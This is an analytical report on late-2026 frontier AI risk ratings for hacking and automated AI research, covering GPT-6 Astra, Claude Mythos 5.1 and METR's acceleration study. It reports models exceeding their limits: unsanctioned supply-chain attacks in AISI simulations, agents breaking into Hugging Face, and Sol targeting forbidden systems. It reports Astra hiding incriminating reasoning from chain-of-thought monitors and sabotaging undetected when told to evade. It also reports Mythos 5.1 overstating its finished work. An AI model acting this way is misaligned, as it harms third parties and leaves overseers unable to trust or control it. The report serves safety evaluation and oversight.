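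Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The classifier could be blocking fewer requests because it is better at recognising harmless ones, which would not reduce safety. The safety margin could also be narrower, which would let more attacks through unless the classifier had improved as well. Block counts don't show which explanation is right. The best evidence would come from running the same attacks against both models, in a comparison like the one Anthropic made in September. Even if both models resisted attacks equally well, the risk would be somewhat higher, because each request that got through would reach a more capable model.

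### The pause on new public releases

On 30 November, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and said the company would also delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

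The pause may be consistent with Anthropic's confidence in Fable 5.2's safeguards, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. Fable 5.1 had a wider margin for the same reason. By November, however, Anthropic was no longer willing to handle the next increase in ability just by blocking more borderline requests, which would have brought back the false alarms it had spent five months reducing.

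The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted defenders, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. But smaller organisations outside the access programmes would be left with older tools. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic is right to end the pause if it published how often determined attackers get through the new filters and how much legitimate security work the filters block.

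## GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: reaching OpenAI's highest cyber risk level

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra almost three months before Anthropic's pause, and chose to release the model. On 1 September 2026, it rated Astra Critical for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Less than eight weeks earlier, it had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On 3 September, OpenAI began a staged release of Astra that would extend to paying ChatGPT users.

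### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

By July, Sol was clearly past the High threshold. OpenAI had replaced its old capture-the-flag tasks with 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, and it reported that Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. The two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, also passed the threshold, so all three were rated High. The remaining question was whether Sol had reached Critical.

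OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP, a test it had introduced for GPT-5.5, in which a model spends days looking for flaws in real, widely used software. Sol reproduced crashes and identified their causes. In its best runs against hardened programs, it gained enough limited control to leak or alter memory, or to disrupt the program's flow of instructions. It never combined several of these steps, as a complete attack requires.

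OpenAI blamed Sol's judgement about which leads to pursue, as it had with GPT-5.5. It described the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time", so Sol apparently failed even with some help choosing a direction.

Outside testers differed on how much Sol improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular judged it equal or slightly stronger. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which involves finding unknown flaws in current software and devices, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine in the hardest group. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger improvement. Sol completed AISI's 32-step corporate network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On "Doing Life", the network with basic defences, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished.

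Both sets of results fit a High rating. The network that Sol could cross was small and weakly defended, and Irregular found that the model was still limited against hardened targets.

OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that wide access would therefore let defenders repair software before models could attack it. It released Sol with safeguards that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and let users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI warned that the time defenders had to make these repairs might shrink. Four weeks later, it had a model that it could not confidently rate below Critical, its highest cyber risk level.

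### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI reached that view of Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. Earlier, AI agents taking the ExploitGym test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training runs for two weeks to isolate its systems better, which interrupted some of Astra's training. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

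The August measures covered all of OpenAI's work with Astra. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and can trigger a security response.

OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security standards for them. It restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

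Astra also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, before OpenAI's staff could use it. Their use was then restricted for a period before Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. In February, OpenAI had put controls on customers' use of GPT-5.3-Codex but had mostly checked its own use afterward. With Astra, it put internal controls in place before staff used the model, which makes more sense for a model that could do damage without a malicious user.

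*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first users of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had followed its "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to say what that involved.

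### Astra's scores beside Sol's

These results come from the system card and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran the exploit-writing tests without its production safeguards.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recent flaws in the same engine | 11.5% (5.5% with a strict turn limit) | 39.0% |
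| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | Work out how compiled programs behave | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | The same | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit unknown flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

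Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result in the table. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and OpenAI suspects that it had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. The scoring rule is also generous, because one success in five attempts earns full credit for a flaw. OpenAI had recently changed this rule to match the public leaderboard, which raised scores slightly.

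To reduce memorisation, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's score fell to 39.0%. Having fewer memorised flaws may explain the drop, but so may two other changes: the new version gives no credit for partial progress, and it requires models to attack official releases of Chrome for Linux. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the highest achievable score could be well below 100%.

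OpenAI published two scores for Sol on this test. The main results list 5.5%, but according to a footnote, a limit of 300 turns cut Sol's attempts short. When Sol hit fewer limits, it scored 11.5%. The second score is the fairer baseline because a real user or attacker would not face that limit. With that baseline, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's, rather than about seven times. Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits, which it could not have done from memory.

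On ExploitGym, the 12-point gap means about 105 more working exploits across the benchmark's 869 flaws. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for both models, leaving only a token cap. It also listed a score of 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, almost the same as Sol's. The set-ups may have differed, but the similar scores are consistent with the companies' ratings, since Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below its tier for autonomous operations and OpenAI kept Sol below Critical.

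Astra's lead over Sol was smaller, at 6 points, on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws. The model receives the source code of a vulnerable JavaScript engine and a broad description of the type of flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. As with Anthropic's models, the bigger differences were in exploitation, although Sol's score of 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro also left less room for improvement.

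SRE-Bench was new in the Astra card. It tests reverse engineering, which both attackers and defenders need when they have a compiled program but not its source code. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, which cover network software, device firmware and malware removal. A model solves a challenge only if it meets all six of the challenge's objectives. With four attempts per challenge, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

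SRE-Bench uses privately written programs, so a model should not have seen them in training. But all 262 programs come from just 19 originals, varied with different compiler settings and protections. A model that understands one original may solve many of its variants, so the test is less broad than one with 262 unrelated programs. Astra also scored 99.2% within four attempts, which leaves little room to measure improvement in a stronger model.

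Sandbox Bench matters for OpenAI's own security because its 22 targets resemble the runtimes, parsers and proxies that OpenAI uses around its agents to execute code, read files and control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies, while Sol broke only one runtime. A first layer of defense built from such software would have stopped Astra only about half the time, compared with nearly every time for Sol, though OpenAI also uses containers and hardened virtual machines.

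Irregular's results support the claim of a large jump. Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, at roughly a third of the cost per success. Irregular reran Sol for this comparison, and Sol solved 15% of the challenges, up from just under 10% in July. Comparing Astra with the July figure would have made the improvement look fourfold. Astra did not clearly improve at avoiding detection, averaging 52% compared with Sol's 56% in July.

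### The attacks that decided the rating

Most of these benchmarks could not show that Astra had reached Critical, because they supply known flaws. Critical involves exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems or carrying out new kinds of attack on them. FrontierCyber comes closer to testing this, and Astra's successes there included unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in its hardest group.

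OpenAI's own experts supplied the missing evidence by testing Astra on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened against attack. They gave Astra the goal, the target's source code and builds, and common research tools. It worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that take on parts of the work.

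The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas, point to promising code or steer Astra away from dead ends. Choosing leads had been Sol's main weakness, so expert guidance could have hidden the same weakness in Astra.

In the browser test, Astra spent 29 hours finding several unknown flaws and combining them into an attack. When someone opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which it did in another 12 hours. Without this second step, the result would have had the same weakness as the Firefox test, in which Anthropic had removed the browser's outer defences.

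In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On 1 September OpenAI said the attack combined multiple flaws, but in the system card it said Astra had found several and used one. Either would be a serious success against a hardened target.

The decisive difference from July was that Astra built working exploits for hardened software without guidance, whereas Sol had found only pieces of them. OpenAI based the rating on all its evidence, but if these two attacks had failed, the remaining results would have looked like those of a much stronger High model.

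The published evidence falls short of the full definition of Critical. OpenAI described successful attacks on two hardened targets, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems and to exploits of "all severity levels". OpenAI withheld the product names and methods because some systems might still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot check how well defended the targets were. It also did not report Sol attempting the same exercise. OpenAI had retired VulnLMP, the test whose results had kept Sol below Critical, and gave no VulnLMP result for Astra. FrontierCyber compares the two models on real products, but neither broke into a fully hardened target there.

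The difference between a High and a Critical rating can be small. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an August version of Sol trained for security work, found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that together allowed an escape from the engine's inner sandbox. It also found a chain of flaws in a popular mobile operating system that could give an untrusted app wider control of the phone. OpenAI rated the model High, possibly because its researchers guided this work and the Critical definition excludes human help. The browser attack was also incomplete, because an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

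OpenAI was nevertheless right to rate Astra Critical. Browsers and operating system kernels are among the most heavily defended programs in ordinary use, and it would be odd to wait for more successful attacks before applying stronger controls. The case is also stronger than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when OpenAI could not rule out a High rating but had no direct proof that the model warranted it.

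### Safeguards against users and against the model itself

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to guard against people using the model to attack well-defended systems and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had requested. For misuse by people, OpenAI planned for three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, sabotage of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

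Astra's training is the first protection. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because attacker models designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the test was not limited to attacks like those in its training. For accounts that appear risky, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting in which Astra also refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence.

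Classifiers are another safeguard, and some read Astra's internal activations while it writes. If these detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a second check either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI introduced this method with GPT-5.6 and had to retrain the classifiers for Astra because each model has different activation patterns.

OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra to catch harmful actions by the model itself. The monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. Because the monitor runs while Astra is working, some harm may occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests that developers send through OpenAI's interface, because those requests have no identifier linking them into one conversation.

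The new monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, which became less reliable as evidence with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These results come largely from tests that asked for evasion, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The results still weaken the case for treating the monitor as a strong second line of defence.

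Four private companies attacked the safeguards before release. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked each request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, under which a jailbreak must unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to provide it. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Although the stakes were higher for Astra, its card has no section on attempts by the AI Security Institute to defeat the safeguards, as the GPT-5.6 card did.

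### Daybreak and the difference between ability and willingness

Daybreak is OpenAI's newer name for Trusted Access for Cyber. Three days after the August warning about Astra, OpenAI divided the programme into two levels, as it explained in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). With ordinary access included, there are three ways to use its models for security work:

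| Access | Models | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General-purpose models with full safeguards | Reviewing code and patching flaws |
| Daybreak Blue | The same general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Models trained specially for cybersecurity | Advanced vulnerability research, writing exploits to confirm flaws, and authorised attack exercises |

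The expansion was partly a response to complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders found the leading AI models often refused their requests. Applicants to Daybreak have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. From September, OpenAI also required people with individual accounts to use hardware security keys.

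OpenAI created the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to show how much each level unlocks. It measures how often a model carries out, rather than refuses, requests for advanced and potentially dangerous help, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue.

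These figures are a poor guide to which model is best at hacking. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed more than 60 times as many requests as Sol, mostly because it was trained to refuse less. The two had similar abilities, and OpenAI rated both High. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, while Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns and wrote better vulnerability reports.

GPT-6 Astra was far more capable than GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests, even with Daybreak Blue. Judging risk by completion rates would have ranked GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated High, as the more dangerous model. OpenAI needs both measurements because a risk rating should depend on what a model can do without safeguards, while the completion rate measures how much of that ability a cooperative user can reach, though not what an attacker could extract with a jailbreak.

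Daybreak Blue makes a much greater difference to less extreme work:

| Requests completed | Sol, ordinary | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack exercises | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. But at launch, OpenAI gave most defenders only ordinary access to Astra. With that access, Astra refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. A small group of testers could use it for advanced work first, and Daybreak Blue was to follow in the coming weeks. The delay gave OpenAI time to observe the safeguards in use, but many defenders had to keep using weaker models for work that Astra could do.

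The jump from 2.4% to 92% explains why Daybreak Blue accounts need security keys. Someone who took over an account would avoid most of the public version's refusals without a jailbreak. OpenAI would then have to detect the misuse through monitoring.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The Institute's results support OpenAI's view of Astra's ability but complicate its account of how well the model behaves.

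On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, the Institute's hardest cyber range. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the network that Sol had completed in 7 of 10 attempts. Its designers planted no route through it, so a model has to find unplanned weaknesses. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range without human help in every completed run, while Sol never solved it.

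This is the strongest outside evidence for the Critical rating, though it came three months later. The Institute tested whether a model could plan and complete an attack on a whole network, which is closer to the second part of the Critical definition than the attacks on single programs that OpenAI's experts had tested. The Institute's test also shows the difference between Astra and Sol much more clearly than its older ranges could have, because Sol already succeeded on The Last Ones most of the time.

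*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zero Energy is a simulation, and the Institute disabled the models' safeguards, so the result does not mean that a member of the public could get Astra to do the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

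The other finding comes from cybersecurity tests that the Institute ran before Astra's release, in a simulated world where another AI model played the part of the computers and websites. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked, including through supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through the software it relies on. Astra did this more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. The Institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block such actions, so the tests measured what Astra would attempt rather than what would happen in normal use.

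OpenAI had reported the opposite trend. In its test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted forbidden systems in about half the runs and Astra in none. The results can both be true because OpenAI tested one kind of temptation, modelled on a failure it already knew about, while the Institute used different scenarios. A model may learn to avoid a familiar mistake without learning the general rule behind it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

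The disagreement matters for the release decision because OpenAI described alignment as its main protection against harmful actions by the model itself. The Institute's result suggests that OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring and classifiers for that protection than its own tests implied.

### GPT-6 Cyber: the same rating with fewer refusals

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that combines Astra's ability with the greater willingness of OpenAI's specialised models. It is trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Like Astra, it is rated Critical, but its release was much narrower. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the restriction to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

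According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the first users of GPT-6 Cyber were selected customers in Daybreak Red, and OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of that level. OpenAI could offer Astra to the public despite its hacking ability because Astra refuses most dangerous requests. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to accept more of them, so OpenAI has to rely much more on choosing its users well.

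OpenAI's main figure for GPT-6 Cyber comes from a test on Linux, in which the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Sol had exploited 166 in the same harness. Using one harness removes a common source of error, and a nearly sixfold increase is too large to be chance. But Sol is a poor baseline for judging the specialised training, because GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra and much of the increase may come from Astra's general improvement over Sol. Testing Astra in the same harness would separate the two effects.

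GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous specialised model. GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4% in September. If the test set-ups were alike, these scores suggest that about 10 of the 16 percentage points gained came from the move to Astra and about 6 from the specialised training.

The results on real software are harder to attribute to the test design. GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Mozilla's classification is a useful outside check because Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own browser.

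A model that refuses less also needs to be better at staying on the right target. Security professionals are authorised to attack particular systems, and an agent working for them may break the law if it strays onto a neighbouring one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber with this in mind, but the Institute's experience with Astra is a reason for outside testing in scenarios that OpenAI did not design.

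## Coding tests and the threshold for automated AI research

AI companies also use coding results to judge whether a model could automate AI research, which could be dangerous even without an attacker. Much of the work of building a model is programming: writing the training code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. A model that could do this work alone might help its company build the next model faster, and that model might speed up the one after it, until people had too little time to test each model and prepare its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore set thresholds for automated AI research as well as for hacking.

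### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the second condition by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

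A company could meet the second condition long before the first. If models did most of the routine work, progress might speed up a great deal while every researcher kept their job. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

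Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company has since changed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July wording. For the threshold to be crossed, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to automated research rather than to extra computing power or other inputs. Because of the words "expect" and "plausibly", Anthropic could cross the threshold before it had measured a doubling and traced it to AI.

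Both versions concern the company's progress, which rises more slowly than each employee's output. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they reported being about four times as productive as without AI, but Anthropic estimated the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of that assessment, attributes this to diminishing returns. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't give them more chips.

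OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its High level for self-improvement below Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is closer to Anthropic's. It requires either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

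An assistant's value to researchers can rise faster than its success rate, because someone has to check its work whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the assistant's attempt takes half an hour. If the assistant succeeds a quarter of the time, delegating saves an average of 45 minutes of work, or 15 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. If it succeeds half the time, the net saving is an hour, four times as much.

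### Research tasks that models outgrew

Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks with human scores for comparison. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of them, so Anthropic did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1.

Short, well-defined research tasks were useful mainly while models failed them, because a model that can't finish one clearly can't replace a researcher. A model that passes may still be unable to choose a worthwhile question or notice that a month-long project is going wrong. Once models passed, Anthropic lost its easiest way to rule out automation and had nothing equally concrete to replace it. In August it said it was less confident than in earlier reports that the risk was low, partly for this reason.

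The most important evidence on Mythos 5.1 came instead from Anthropic's own staff, who used the model for research and engineering before its release. They found that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished, or ignored key instructions. It sometimes repeated an action that plainly wasn't working or destroyed its own work. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

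These are real obstacles to working without supervision. But most are reliability problems, which training might fix quickly, and the card gives no examples to help outsiders judge how serious they are.

### CoBench and its disagreement with the staff

Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers have already solved. The model gets the codebase, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood just before the engineers solved it. A second model then compares the answer with the cause the engineers identified, which the model under test cannot see.

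CoBench is much closer to a researcher's job than an ordinary coding benchmark is, because the evidence is scattered and partly irrelevant, and nobody has written a clear description of the bug. The answers are also in private records, so a model is less likely to have learned them from public training data. However, CoBench covers only diagnosis, not deciding which experiment to run or whether a result matters.

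Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

Anthropic sided with its staff. It suggested that the lower score might be an artifact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate for less time than Opus 5 on the same token budget. It added that this probably had little effect on the model's absolute score, so the comparison with the 85% threshold was still valid.

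The first part of this reasoning is cautious, because Anthropic discounted a result that made its new model look weaker, and underrating a model is the more dangerous error in a risk assessment. Anthropic could also have tested its explanation for the result. Its ExploitBench harness already prompts a model to continue when it stops early. Using the same prompt on CoBench would show whether Mythos 5.1 overtakes Opus 5 when it keeps looking.

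The second part needs more support. If short investigations put Mythos 5.1 behind Opus 5, they also lowered its absolute score, and Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much. The claim is plausible because the two models scored close together, so a small loss would explain their order, and correcting for it would not bring either near 85%. A run with longer investigations would settle this question too.

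The same anomaly appeared in an earlier CoBench run on a slightly different set of problems, where Mythos 5 scored somewhat below the older Mythos Preview. CoBench therefore seems too coarse to rank models of similar ability, but it can still show that all of them are below the threshold. Where to set the threshold is a judgement, since no model or person that could replace the whole research staff has ever taken the test.

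### METR's tests of Mythos 5.1

METR (2026) also assessed Mythos 5.1's research ability before release. It had ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It ran three tests of its own:

| Test | What the model does | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Speeds up the training of a small language model, with limited resources | Markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
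| Sunlight | Carries out open-ended research and writes a report | Below expert level |
| Language Model Conceptual Argumentation | Reasons about conceptual arguments | Below expert level |

The split follows the kind of feedback each task offers. In the speedrun, the model can try a change, time the result and try again. METR also thought the model's training might have targeted similar tasks. The other two tasks require more judgement, and the model can't use timing to check whether it is improving.

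METR expects that much real AI research lacks the quick, clear feedback that helps models do their best. An experiment may take days and use a lot of computing power, so a researcher has to predict which ideas are worth trying. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 would noticeably speed up researchers but probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Coding benchmarks mostly provide quick, clear feedback, which is a good reason not to treat a high coding score as a measure of research ability.

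METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, as Anthropic said, but METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR looked at the second condition, the pace of progress, in a separate and much deeper study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They then compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, before and after October 2025:

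| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's index may understate how good its older models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

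*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

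Whether these numbers meet Anthropic's threshold depends on how the threshold is interpreted. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace, so METR's central estimate supports Anthropic on this reading. On the July wording, as Cotra summarises it, the overall pace must double and AI must be a plausible cause. Increases from other causes then don't have to be subtracted, and 1.9 rounds to 2.

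The multiple also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than the average in METR's baseline, the multiple would be smaller.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. That is considerably better than an unsupported company statement, but readers still can't check the 80% figure.

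Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up research was accurate, but it didn't convey how close the company's estimate was to a factor of two. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

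### What a doubling would require of researchers

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why with a simple calculation. A model's ability grows through more training compute and through better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, triple what they did before.

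Discovering better methods takes both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress would take nine times as much effective labour. Cotra also uses other starting assumptions and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

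Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which fits this result surprisingly well but only weakly confirms it. METR suspected that staff had overestimated the fourfold gain they reported for Mythos Preview, and in its May review it had criticised the sample size and question framing of an Anthropic staff survey.

Code output is a less subjective measure. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The result depends on a line of code still being worth as much as before, and agents may write longer code for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

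### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its estimate, and again judged that the threshold for automated research did not apply. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and misalignment but rejected this one, arguing that it was incompatible with METR's estimate of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

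That week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In September, it had argued that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the company's researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It had also warned that those measures lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

The first half of that case probably held for Mythos 5.2 too. METR (2026) called the new model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR wrote this in September, before finishing the larger study, and did not revise it to reflect what it learned from that study.

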